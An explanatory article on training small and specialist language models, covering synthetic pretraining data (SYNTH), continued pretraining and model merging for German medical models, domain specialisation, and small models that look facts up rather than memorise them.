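Microsoft's Phi models popularized training on model-written text. In 2023, Microsoft trained Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, mostly on textbooks written by a language model, and it matched the scores of much larger models. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the French company PleIAs and several universities, argues that writing everything as textbooks left too little variety. Microsoft trained later Phi models on selected web pages again.

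The paper introduces SYNTH, a collection of almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages. Its main sources are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's editors had marked 50,000 of these as especially important, and the researchers added the rest to cover more law, medicine and chemistry. They also used several thousand Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking.

To turn these sources into training text, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce about 81,000 examples of the kinds of text they wanted. They used the examples to tune smaller models, mainly versions of Google's Gemma-3 12B. One tuned model writes a question that a given passage could answer. Another receives the question, the passage and a related passage, and writes its reasoning and an answer.

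Each passage goes through this process about 100 times. To keep the questions varied, a program randomly chooses settings such as the language, the difficulty and whether the imagined user is an expert, a professional or an informal reader. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer. Other parts of SYNTH cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and answering from supplied documents.

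A model trained on SYNTH sees requests and replies from the start of pretraining and has no separate instruction tuning. Luo and colleagues also worked backwards from old passages to instructions, but used the results only in the tuning stage of TypewriterLM.

### How SYNTH compares with ordinary text

The researchers trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH. They also trained two controls with the same architecture and number of training steps, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDF files from the web. Neither control could produce valid answers to multiple-choice questions after pretraining, so the researchers tuned both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions. The table shows their average scores.

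| Pretraining text | Later tuning | Multiple choice (22 tests) | Open questions (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Yes | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDFs | Yes | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | None | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The SYNTH models beat the controls by 16–17 points on multiple choice and 11–14 points on open questions. But the controls did hardly better than guessing on multiple choice, so the comparison is weak evidence of how SYNTH would do against a competent model trained on web text. Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on hundreds of times as much text, beat the SYNTH models by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 0.7 points on open questions.

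The Wikipedia control is still useful because its training text covered far more subjects than SYNTH's selected articles. SYNTH's advantage must therefore come mostly from how its text presents information, or from something that Gemini and Gemma added. Repetition may have hurt the Wikipedia control, which was trained on its text about 17 times, but the PDF control made only slightly more than one pass and did no better on multiple choice.

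SYNTH's models scored well below Qwen on the science questions in ARC-Challenge and on GeoBench, a geography test. The paper attributes this to the narrow selection of source articles, because broad knowledge from the web helps on these tests.

The researchers also asked their largest model about 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles they hadn't selected. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of subjects from the selected articles. When it did answer, 62% of the checkable facts were correct, compared with 82% for subjects from the selected articles. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters at a time, declined for only 7% of the outside subjects and got 81% of the checkable facts right.

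Someone who alludes to a little-known film would therefore do better with a model trained on a wider range of text. However, the SYNTH model often declined to answer, whereas LittleLearner made something up about Schrödinger's cat. The SYNTH model probably learned to decline from the examples of refusals and corrections in its training data. This could be useful when an instruction contains an unfamiliar reference, but the researchers asked about each subject directly. A model might decline to describe a film but still confidently write a speech in its style.

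### The missing instruction-following score

*It's All Training* describes following instructions as a native ability of SYNTH-trained models, but gives no score on IFEval or a similar test. The model card for PleIAs' *Baguettotron*, one of these models, lists results on general knowledge, mathematics and retrieval. The closest evidence of this ability is that the SYNTH model could answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format without any tuning.

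An experiment with *tool calling*, in which a model writes a command for another program to run, shows a limit of this approach. SYNTH contains no examples of tool calling, and the 600-million-parameter model produced no tool calls. After the researchers trained it on another 1.5 billion tokens, most of them tool-calling examples, its score rose to 53.1%, compared with 49.2% for FunctionGemma-270M, a smaller Google model built for tool calling. The researchers acknowledge that developers who use only synthetic text have to plan for many behaviours that ordinary text might teach anyway. The different ways users phrase requests could be just as hard to list in advance.

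Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) measured instruction following in *MixtureVitae*. They built a collection of 211 billion tokens, mostly from openly licensed and public-domain sources. To test what its main parts contributed, they trained three models, each on 100 billion tokens: one on the full collection, one on the collection without web pages, and one on the collection without the part they call "Instructions".

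| Training text | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (MBPP) | Instruction following (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 47% | 34% | 14% |
| Without web pages | 41% | 33% | 18% |
| Without "Instructions" | 3% | 14% | 19% |

Removing the instruction data reduced the mathematics score to almost nothing, while removing the web pages lowered it by only six points. But "Instructions" also included the mixture's mathematics data and the practice problems that come with GSM8K, so the result mainly shows that a model needs to practise mathematics, rather than that instruction data is more useful than wide reading. Removing "Instructions" didn't lower the IFEval score. All three models did poorly on that test, so the differences between them mean little, but the experiment gives no sign that instruction data in pretraining improved instruction following.

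Nguyen and colleagues also removed Wikipedia articles about films, sporting events and living people, partly so that models would memorise fewer facts about individuals. Those articles cover much of what people allude to, but the study did not test how removing them affected the models' understanding of allusions.

Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, is another reason not to infer how well a model follows instructions from its other scores. It did well on mathematics and science questions, but Microsoft reported that it was weaker at following detailed instructions, especially about format. Microsoft attributed this to synthetic training data that focused on question answering and reasoning. Better training data for following instructions might therefore have fixed the problem without more cultural knowledge.

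### Knowledge inherited through synthetic text

Gemini and Gemma wrote the training text in SYNTH, and they had learned from very broad collections. Their knowledge of idioms, films and conversation could have passed into SYNTH even though its facts come from selected articles, so we can't conclude from SYNTH that a model can learn to understand people from an encyclopedia alone.

The articles constrain the facts in an answer much more tightly than they constrain the wording of the question. When Gemma writes a question for an "informal reader", it must rely on what it has learned about how such people write. Some questions also have a setting for indirect or spoken style. If Gemma writes "Can you give me the volcano article in a nutshell?", a model trained on the answer can learn what "in a nutshell" means without seeing a definition.

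Creative writing leaves even more room for this, because its prompts don't depend on the articles. They specify things like a style, a persona or a letter to avoid. Gemini's creative writing examples total 29.6 million tokens, more than for any other task. A model trained on these stories and poems could learn how a pirate or a noir detective talks, even if the selected articles describe neither.

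The researchers searched SYNTH for the titles of the 600 Wikipedia articles they had left out, and 298 appeared at least once. Some matches were common phrases, and Wikipedia articles often mention each other's subjects, so the search doesn't prove that Gemini or Gemma added outside knowledge. But it shows that choosing the source articles doesn't fully determine which names a model encounters.

The knowledge that synthetic text passes on from a larger model probably doesn't explain all of its benefit. Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, found that training on a model's summaries of web pages worked nearly as well as training on Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks modelled on Phi's. It concluded that synthetic data is "not just knowledge distillation". Clearer and more concise text seems to help too. But that finding concerns overall performance, and a model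 could learn a few hundred idioms without much effect on its overall score.

The same problem affects LittleLearner's instruction data, which Gemini rewrote, and talkie's later training, which used Claude. TypewriterLM came closer to avoiding it, because the model itself generated the instructions in its large tuning set. Inherited knowledge is welcome to a developer who just wants a capable small model, but that developer still depends on someone else having trained a larger model on broad text.

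Researchers could measure the inheritance by making a second version of SYNTH from the same articles, with every idiom and allusion in the questions and answers replaced by plain wording. They could then train one model on each version and ask both to "put the Leeds contract on ice". If only the model trained on the original version postponed the contract, it must have learned the idiom from the wording that Gemini and Gemma supplied or preserved. To check that both models could do the task, researchers could also ask them in plain words to postpone the contract.

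## Specialist models for medicine, finance and code

LittleLearner and SYNTH restricted their models' training text for scientific reasons. Hospitals, banks and software companies have a practical reason to want a narrow model: they need it to be good at their own work and cheap to run. But they rarely use one trained only on medical or financial text. Developers usually take an existing general model and pretrain it further on text from one domain, a method called *continued pretraining*.

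Tests of a model made this way can show whether narrow training damages its ability to follow instructions, but not whether a model could follow them without training on general text, because this model has already been trained on a wide range of text.

### DeFineMed, a family of German medical models

Data protection rules make it impractical for German hospitals to send patient records to a model on another company's servers. The hospitals need models small enough to run on their own computers, but small models tend to be weak on German medical terms. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues tried to fix this weakness with continued pretraining (*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, 2026).

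A general model labelled about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not. A small classifier trained on those labels then selected the text from 428 million pages, keeping 7.3 million pages with 5.1 billion words. The labelling prompt specified scientific text and excluded news stories and similar writing by people who weren't medical experts. The collection is therefore narrow in style as well as subject, and probably contains little of the language patients use to describe their symptoms.

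Doll and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on this text and then merged each one with its original version. They called the merged models DeFineMed. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of German multiple-choice medical questions.

| Starting model | Original | After medical text | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
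| Mistral Small (24B) | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |

Almost half of Qwen's 5.8-point gain seems to have come from training on more German text. As a control, Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen on the same amount of randomly chosen German web text, less than 1% of it medical, and this copy scored 61.7%. The medical text added about 3 points to that, but this figure is uncertain because the test used only four sets of questions.

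The researchers also tested the models on open medical questions, with GPT-4.1-mini choosing the better of two answers. The original Qwen2.5-7B beat the original Mistral Small, a model three times its size, only 9% of the time. After medical training and merging, Qwen won 31% of the time. It also beat the original Qwen by 66% to 33%. Length may explain part of this improvement, because the merged 7-billion-parameter models wrote longer answers and the judge's instructions included completeness as a criterion.

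### Losing the ability to follow instructions

Continued pretraining teaches a model to continue medical documents rather than answer requests. It also changes parameters that instruction tuning had already adjusted. Doll and colleagues report that their models lost some of their ability to follow instructions, but they didn't measure how much. They left the unmerged models out of the comparison on open questions because that test required following instructions. GPT-4.1 also checked answers for a list of mistakes that included ignoring instructions, but the paper doesn't discuss the results for that item.

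The models don't seem to have lost general knowledge. On five tests of subjects such as school mathematics and everyday situations, Qwen's average rose from 60.5% to 62.6% after medical training, before any merging. A model can apparently gain knowledge while getting worse at following instructions. Hewitt and colleagues needed very little tuning to make a pretrained model answer requests, so it isn't surprising that billions of words of further pretraining can partly undo that behaviour.

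### How merging works

*Model merging* combines the parameters of two models into one model without further training. If a parameter is 0.40 in the original chat model and medical training raises it to 0.60, a merge halfway between the two sets it to 0.50, which undoes half of the change. Merging works best when both models come from the same starting point, because each parameter then still has roughly the same function in both.

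Doll and colleagues used a variant called *spherical linear interpolation*, or SLERP, which treats a list of parameters as an arrow with a direction and a length:

merged = [sin((1 − t)Ω) × chat + sin(tΩ) × medical] / sin Ω

Here Ω is the angle between the two arrows, and t sets how far the result moves towards the medical model, from 0 to 1. Take two tiny models with two parameters each, (1, 0) for the chat model and (0.6, 0.8) for the medical one. Both arrows have a length of 1, and the angle between them is about 53 degrees. With t = 0.5, the formula multiplies each list by about 0.56 and adds them:

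0.56 × (1, 0) + 0.56 × (0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.89, 0.45)

The merged arrow also has a length of 1. An ordinary average would give (0.8, 0.4), which is about 11% shorter. A model and its further-trained copy are usually much closer together than these two arrows, so the two methods give similar results.

The researchers varied t within each model. In the first layer, the parts that carry information between words came entirely from the chat model, and the parts that process each word separately came entirely from the medical model. In the last layer, the sources were reversed. The researchers took this scheme from earlier work and didn't adjust it for the largest model.

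Developers can also try to prevent the loss during training. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) describes earlier research in which adding some of the original training text to the new text, as little as 1–5%, reduced forgetting. Doll and colleagues didn't compare that approach with merging.

### Failures that remained after merging

GPT-4.1 also checked each model's answers to 216 questions for mistakes. The merged 7-billion-parameter models' answers had fewer invented facts, omissions and contradictions than the originals'. But the merged Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of its answers, compared with 12 for the original. People who ask a question in German don't usually specify that the whole answer should be in German, so mixing languages violates an unstated requirement. Missing cultural knowledge is unlikely to be the cause, since the original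 model usually kept to one language.

The merged Qwen model didn't have this problem. Its answers with spelling mistakes fell from 118 to 41, while Mistral-7B's rose from 85 to 125, even though the two models are similar in size and went through the same procedure. Both became wordier, which the researchers attributed to the style of the medical texts. They concluded that merging alone isn't enough and recommended further instruction tuning on medical tasks.

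Mistral Small made few mistakes before or after merging. The merged version did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the judge preferred the original's answers on open questions. The researchers suspect that the merge settings didn't suit the larger model. A hospital that chose between the two by exam score alone could pick the one that answers open questions less well.

### How much computing specialisation saves

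Filtering text by subject can also save computation. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages. One set of models trained once on a general collection of about 58 billion tokens. Other sets trained on legal, medical or accounting pages from that collection. Each subject had about 8.4 billion tokens, which were repeated seven times so that every model trained for equally long.

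The legal test consisted of 478 multiple-choice questions from Brazilian bar exams. The researchers scored each answer by the probability P that the model gave to the correct letter:

perplexity = 1 / P(correct letter)

A model that gives the correct letter a probability of 0.5 scores 2, and one that gives it 0.8 scores 1.25, so lower is better.

The legal models achieved lower perplexity than the general models at every size. They also needed less compute than the general models to reach their best scores, by a factor of 1.6 at 1.5 billion parameters and 4.3 at 14 billion. The researchers had expected specialisation to help larger models less, because a large model has room for both general and specialist knowledge.

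The 4.3-fold saving compares how much training each model needed to reach its own best score, not to reach the same score. The 14-billion-parameter legal model peaked after 12.6 billion tokens, which implies that its general counterpart peaked after about 54 billion. That is close to the end of training, so the general model might have kept improving with more text. The large legal model may also have peaked early because it started memorising the repeated pages. It peaked after only one and a half passes through them, compared with four for the smallest legal model. The calculation also leaves out Qwen's original pretraining, which all the models shared.

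On Portuguese exams in other subjects, the general models did better, as one would expect. The study didn't test whether any of the models could carry out a request. Drafting a lawyer's letter to a difficult client, for example, takes more than choosing the right multiple-choice answers on a bar exam.

### Medical training from the beginning

The Chinese company Baichuan argues that a serious medical model should focus on medicine from the start of pretraining. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that, in preliminary experiments, continued pretraining of a well-trained model could hardly improve its medical ability without harming its general ability. The paper gives no figures for these experiments. The DeFineMed results only partly support this claim, because those models lost some ability to follow instructions but improved on general tests.

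Baichuan trained its medical model from scratch on both general and medical data. It assembled 20 trillion tokens of general data, including 12 trillion in English, 4 trillion in Chinese and 2 trillion of computer code, and more than a trillion tokens from medical sources chosen by experts. Training began with easier general text, and the share of medical text increased later. The paper describes strong medical ability as "inseparable from strong general capabilities".

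Baichuan's model, trained from scratch with 14 billion parameters, averaged 72.2% on 22 medical tests. Qwen2.5 scored 65.4% at the same size and 70.5% with 72 billion parameters, while GPT-4o scored 75.0%. These results show that Baichuan's recipe worked, but not that training from scratch was the reason. Testing that would have required training an existing general model on the same medical text.

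Baichuan's developers reduced the share of entertainment, news and social media in the general text, where many references to films and comedy would appear. But they included online patients' questions because patients often use nonstandard terms, and they trained the model to match those terms with the official ones. They evidently didn't expect textbooks alone to teach a model how patients talk. The paper doesn't report how either choice affected the model's understanding of everyday language.

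Seto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains*, tested more directly how much general training a specialist needs. The researchers, who work at Apple, sorted web text into 16 groups by topic. They trained one general model, made 16 copies of it, and trained each copy on a different group. If D is the number of general tokens and D′ the number of specialist tokens for each copy, the total is:

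total tokens = D + 16 × D′

For 1.3-billion-parameter models and a total of 720 billion training tokens, the researchers' calculations favoured using 340 billion for general training. That left about 24 billion for each specialist copy, so each was trained on roughly 14 times as much general text as specialist text. With fewer total tokens, models of this size that skipped the general stage did much worse on common question-answering tests.

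General training was especially efficient here because it was done once for all 16 copies. A hospital that needs only one specialist couldn't spread that training across several models. Models with 125 million parameters did best without any general training, which fits the result for the smallest LittleLearner. None of these tests measured how well the specialists followed people's requests.

### BloombergGPT's general half

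The best-known early specialist model for finance was also trained on a broad range of text. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a 50-billion-parameter model that Bloomberg trained from scratch on 51% financial and 49% general text. The general text included Wikipedia, web pages, Books3, film subtitles and old books.

Bloomberg wanted a model that was excellent at finance but could still handle the company's other tasks. The model beat the existing models that Wu and colleagues tested on financial tasks and stayed competitive on general ones. They didn't train a version on financial text alone, so we can't tell what the general half of the training data contributed. A model trained only on company accounts would be unlikely to learn what Hirsch's father meant by "There is a tide".

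Continued pretraining later became a cheaper alternative. Faroz describes FinPythia, which its developers made by training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 24 billion more tokens of financial text. The model's accuracy on financial tasks rose by an average of 8.3 percentage points, while its scores on general tests stayed about the same.

### Do code models need to read English first?

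Training on general text might seem least useful for programming, and an early experiment at OpenAI gave some support to that view. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a model for writing programs. They expected it to do better if it started from GPT-3, which had already been trained on a great deal of English, because people would give it instructions in English. To their surprise, the model that started from GPT-3 learned faster but ended up no better than one that started with random parameters. They suggested that the 159 gigabytes of Python code used for training may have been enough to make up for the difference.

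Their test, HumanEval, has 164 short programming problems. Each gives a function's name and describes what it should do, often with examples of correct output. In one problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, and the description shows the result for three lists. Such tasks leave little for the model to guess. Code also contains English in its comments and descriptions, so even the model trained from scratch could learn the language used in programming instructions.

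Two years later, Meta's results favoured starting from a general model. Meta built the models in *Code Llama* (2023) by training Llama 2 further on code. The 7-billion-parameter version specialised in Python beat the general 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HumanEval and another programming test. According to Malaquias Junior and colleagues, Code Llama also did better than models with the same architecture that Meta trained on code from scratch. The two projects used different starting models and amounts of code, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Starting from Llama 2 may have helped more than starting from GPT-3.

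Other researchers did train models on code alone. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) introduced PolyCoder, which was trained on code in several programming languages and predicted C code better than Codex did. But predicting C is a very different task from interpreting a customer's request to make a checkout page "feel less like a tax return", which requires knowing that people find tax returns tedious.

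Developers also mix code with general text from the start, even when the model isn't meant for programmers. Code from GitHub made up 3.2% of BloombergGPT's training collection in 2023, and code made up 10% of Baichuan-M1's general data, reported in 2025. These mixtures make it harder to distinguish general models from code models and to measure what ordinary prose contributes to programming.

### The case for small specialists

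The strongest claims for small specialists concern agents. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues that most steps in an agent's work are narrow and repetitive. An agent may ask a model thousands of times to extract a date or produce a command in a fixed format. According to the paper, running a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion, and developers can adapt the smaller model to a new task overnight.

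NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument. The paper recommends running small models on consumer graphics chips, which NVIDIA sells, and its examples include NVIDIA's own models and software. But NVIDIA also sells the chips that run large models, so it would profit either way.

The paper responds to the objection that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. It offers four replies:

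- Studies of how performance grows with size usually keep the model's design fixed, but developers can choose a design that suits a small model.
- Developers can fine-tune a small model until it is reliable enough at the task.
- A small model is cheap to run, so it can spend longer reasoning about each answer.
- An agent breaks a complex problem into steps so simple that a broad understanding of language adds little.

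The second reply is convincing for a task that stays the same. A company can collect thousands of invoices and the dates on them, and check whether the model gets the dates right. It can't do this for every joke, novel or film that a customer might mention. More reasoning can help a model connect facts it already has, as it did in the experiment on units, but it can't supply knowledge of a sketch the model has never read about and can't look up.

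Even if an agent breaks a request into simple steps for specialist models, some model first has to work out what the person wants. Suppose a manager writes, "Put the Leeds contract on ice and let the client know." A general model could turn this into two commands, one that changes the contract's status to "postponed" and one that sends the client a notice with the new date. Small specialists could carry out both without having seen the idiom. But if the general model misread the manager's request, the specialists would carry out the wrong commands just as reliably.

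The paper's advice is largely consistent with this division. It recommends large models where open conversation is essential. To replace a large model with small ones, developers first record the calls an agent makes, except those that involve conversation with people. They then group the recorded calls into recurring tasks and fine-tune a small model for each, for which 10,000 to 100,000 examples are usually enough. The examples come from the large model's work, so the specialist models learn some of its interpretations, as SYNTH's models may have done.

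### Fixed tasks and requests from people

Tasks within the same profession can differ in how much interpretation they require. A medical model needs to interpret little when it lists every drug in a discharge letter in a fixed format. But to understand a patient who writes "I've been under the weather since the wedding and my head is killing me", it must know that neither phrase is literal. Training on specialist text may prepare a model very well for the first task but hardly at all for the second.

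Professions also have idioms. Traders call a brief recovery in a falling price a "dead cat bounce", and a finance model would probably learn that expression more reliably from market news than from novels. A specialist model could therefore understand a trader's jargon better than a general model of the same size, but miss the trader's allusion to a television series. The specialist studies described here don't report separate results for jargon or allusions.

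The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes using small models by default, with a large model as a fallback for difficult cases. This would suit obviously difficult instructions, such as a long legal question, better than allusions. A small model could misread the request for a Dead Parrot notice, produce something tidy and give no sign that the request should have gone to the larger model.

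## The proposal for a small model that looks facts up

Specialist models can be small partly because they don't need to know much outside their field. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wants to build a small general model that stores few facts and looks up the rest. If lookup also worked for plays, comedy sketches and idioms, a model could follow instructions that allude to them without having learned the culture behind the allusions.

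### The cognitive core

Karpathy explained the idea to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview that drew wide attention, according to Fortune (2025). He thinks that during pretraining a model memorises much of the internet and separately learns general procedures, such as how to continue a pattern in the prompt. He would keep the procedures, which he calls the *cognitive core*, and delete most of the memories.

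One reason is that facts take up space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of the year an organisation was founded, which nobody can work out from general principles. Even if a model can narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and storing the right one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits. A model can use one rule of arithmetic for any number of sums, but it has to store each founding year separately.

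Stored facts also make a model more expensive to run. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke asks why a model searching an inbox for the most important email should calculate with parameters that store the order of the kings of England. The waste is greatest in models that reason at length, because they repeat the calculation for every word of their reasoning. Some large models reduce this waste by using only part of their parameters at a time.

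Karpathy also suspects that memorised facts hinder generalisation. People are bad at memorising, so they have to look for patterns, whereas a language model can recite a random string after training on it once or twice. He thinks models rely too heavily on what they have memorised and therefore struggle with problems unlike anything on the internet. There is little evidence for this. The smallest LittleLearner beat its control at primary-school mathematics, but the larger ones didn't.

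His most convincing point is that a model works better with text in its prompt than with what it learned in training. A model asked about a book often gives a roughly correct answer, but it does much better with the relevant chapter in its prompt. *Retrieval*, fetching text from a search engine or database and adding it to the prompt, could therefore be better as well as cheaper than storing the knowledge in the model.

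Karpathy guesses that a billion parameters might eventually be enough for a model that thinks well and looks things up when it needs to. In a 2024 post quoted by Willison, he argued that developers first need big models to rewrite the training data for small ones, because examples of thinking are "entangled" with knowledge in that data. He also told Patel that a model should keep "some basic curriculum" of knowledge rather than have to look up everything.

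### Turning facts into database entries

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, tried out part of this idea. They trained small models to look up facts about people, places and other entities instead of memorising them:

1. GPT-4o marked the facts in 1,000 documents. The researchers removed the worst tenth of its annotations and used the rest to train a smaller model.
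2. The smaller model marked up a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens, which produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
3. The researchers pretrained new models on the marked-up text. A sentence in it looks roughly like this: "Napoleon was born on [look up: Napoleon, birth date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769."
4. In use, the model writes the request, a program inserts the closest match from the database, and the model continues.

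Zhao and colleagues left the looked-up values out of the training loss, the penalty for giving the actual next token a low probability:

loss = −Σ mₜ × log P(tokenₜ | earlier tokens)

Here mₜ is 0 for a token in a looked-up value and 1 for almost every other token. The model therefore isn't trained to predict the date inside the brackets. It still learns to predict the date after them, which it can copy from the brackets.

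The table shows results for models with 382 million parameters, with the much larger Llama-2-7B for comparison.

| Model | Correct facts in biographies | Completing facts | Questions on little-known subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0% | 52.0% | 22.7% |
| Limited memory, with database | 31.9% | 58.1% | 50.8% |
| Limited memory, database switched off | 12.8% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 34.0% | 60.5% | 29.2% |

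The limited-memory model came close to Llama on two tests and beat it on the third, although Llama had no database. Switching the database off made the scores much lower, so the model was relying on it. But the model could still complete 38.5% of the facts, so it had memorised some of them or could infer them.

The limited-memory models did about as well as ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding. This supports Karpathy's claim that facts and general ability can be separated, but the models tested were very small and may have had little general ability to lose.

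The experiment provides less evidence about culture, because the database holds only facts that fit the pattern of an entity, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon's date of birth. The meaning of "put on ice" doesn't fit that pattern, and neither does the way the Dead Parrot shopkeeper argues. Whatever Wikipedia contains about such things stayed in the ordinary training text. Zhao and colleagues regard moving other kinds of knowledge out of the model as an open problem.

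### Does reasoning depend on examples?

Goedecke's main objection is that people learn to reason from concrete examples, and can generalise a technique only after using it many times. A model stripped of those examples may therefore lose the technique too. He adds that large models seem to form broader concepts than small ones. For example, a small model has a recognisable pattern for dogs, while a large one also has patterns for animals and pets. If good reasoning needs such concepts, it may not fit into a billion parameters.

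The best reply is that a model may need examples while it learns but not need to remember them afterwards. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that reasoning can fit into a small model. Its model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 94.3% on the 2026 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 671 billion, scored 94.2%. VibeThinker also scored 93.4% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

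On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, VibeThinker scored only 70.2%, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Having the model make 32 attempts at each problem and check the main claims in each raised its score on another mathematics competition from 89.3% to 95.4%, but raised its science score only to 72.9%. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning about checkable problems can be compressed into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs many.

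VibeThinker is better evidence against Goedecke's worry about size than against his worry about examples. It started as an existing pretrained model and was then trained on worked solutions from stronger models, so its training included a huge number of examples. Nobody removed its factual knowledge to test whether it could still reason.

Shared references also differ from mathematics in a way that favours Goedecke's argument. A model can learn a method from many problems about trains without retaining the individual problems. But someone who asks for a speech like Mark Antony's is referring to one particular speech. A model can't work out what that speech was like from a general skill in writing speeches, so it has to have memorized the speech or look it up.

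### Small models tend to search too little

Karpathy's imagined model detects when it lacks a fact, but current small models often don't. In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models of different sizes a search tool and questions that required several facts. The smaller models searched less than the larger ones, even though they had less knowledge. They often made up an answer or failed to write a valid search command.

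The researchers tried two ways of training Qwen3-1.7B on successful searches by the 32-billion-parameter version. In the first, the small model copied the large one's behaviour, including answering some steps from memory. In the second, they kept only examples in which the large model looked everything up. The scores below measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one.

| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus |
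|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Trained to copy the large model | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Trained always to search | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 |

When it always searched, the small model scored close to the large one on the two easier tests, but not on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires long searches. When two versions of the trained small model answered from memory only the 5% of search queries they were most confident about, their HotpotQA scores fell by 4.8 and 9.0 points. The large model's score fell by only 0.3 points.

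Other small search agents show a similar pattern. *LiteResearcher* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter agent that solved 71.3% of the text questions in GAIA, a test of general assistants, but only 27.5% of those in BrowseComp, where answers are very hard to find. An 8-billion-parameter agent in *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) reached 31.4% on BrowseComp, while *SearchArt* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 84.4%. Missing knowledge is only part of the reason for this gap. Long searches filled up LiteResearcher's prompt, and without summaries of earlier steps the agent scored only 20.3%.

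But knowledge does seem to help models search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that more than half of large search agents' queries started from the model's own idea rather than from something it had read. Without any tools, six models correctly answered an average of 26.1% of BrowseComp questions at least once in four attempts. When they had a search tool but no access to the documents that supported the right answer, the figure fell to 6.2%. Irrelevant results apparently kept them from giving answers they could have given from memory.

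The researchers then wrote questions that depended on obscure events from the previous 90 days, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models scored 25 to 40 points lower on these questions than on BrowseComp, although both sets took people about the same effort. A cognitive core would often have to search under similar conditions, with little stored knowledge to suggest likely answers.

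Developers are trying to teach models when to search. *SAAS* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers makes models search too much, while *AdaSearch* (2025) found that a method with a penalty for searching made them search too little. *MetaRAG* (2026) compares a model's estimate of whether it can answer with its decision to search, and uses any mismatch in training. SYNTH's models also learned to decline many questions about subjects that weren't in their training data. In all of this work, the model is given a question and has to judge whether it can answer, but when a model is given an allusion, it may not detect that there is anything to look up.

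### Noticing that a phrase is a reference

What follows is reasoning from related experiments, because none of them tested whether a model can look up the shared references in its instructions. If a model doesn't know a reference and can't guess what it means, three things have to go right:

P(success) = P(notices it) × P(finds the source, having noticed) × P(uses it well, having found it)

Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The model succeeds 36% of the time. A perfect search engine would raise this only to 40%, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise it to about 65%. Whatever the numbers, a better search engine can't help with a phrase the model doesn't look up.

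The easiest case is a request that names a work, such as "Write the outage notice like the Dead Parrot sketch." The capital letters and the word "sketch" show that there is something to look up, and a search for the name would find a description or a transcript. With the transcript in its prompt, a small model might do better than a large one that relies on incomplete knowledge of the sketch from training. It would still have to decide which features of the sketch the engineer wants, and the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues suggests that having the text may not be enough to imitate its style.

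Hirsch's father wrote "There is a tide" without naming Shakespeare or using quotation marks. The literary theorist Michael Riffaterre held that readers detect a hidden source when something in a text doesn't fit. A tide doesn't fit in a note about copper prices, so a model that hadn't been trained on the line might search for it and find *Julius Caesar*. But if the note were to a shipping office, the same words could be an ordinary remark about the harbour, and nothing would prompt a search.

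Finding the source is also much harder when the writer has changed the words. Kovács, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales*, had programs search 31,170 Bible verses for the sources of 189 references that a scholar had identified in the Danish writer's stories. The researchers gave the programs the relevant passages, so the programs didn't have to detect the references themselves. A program that matches words put a correct verse among its first ten results for all 26 close quotations, but for only 11% of the 109 references that shared few words with their source. The best language model without special training reached 16.5% on those. Training another model on examples from the same book raised its score from 13.8% to 33.9%.

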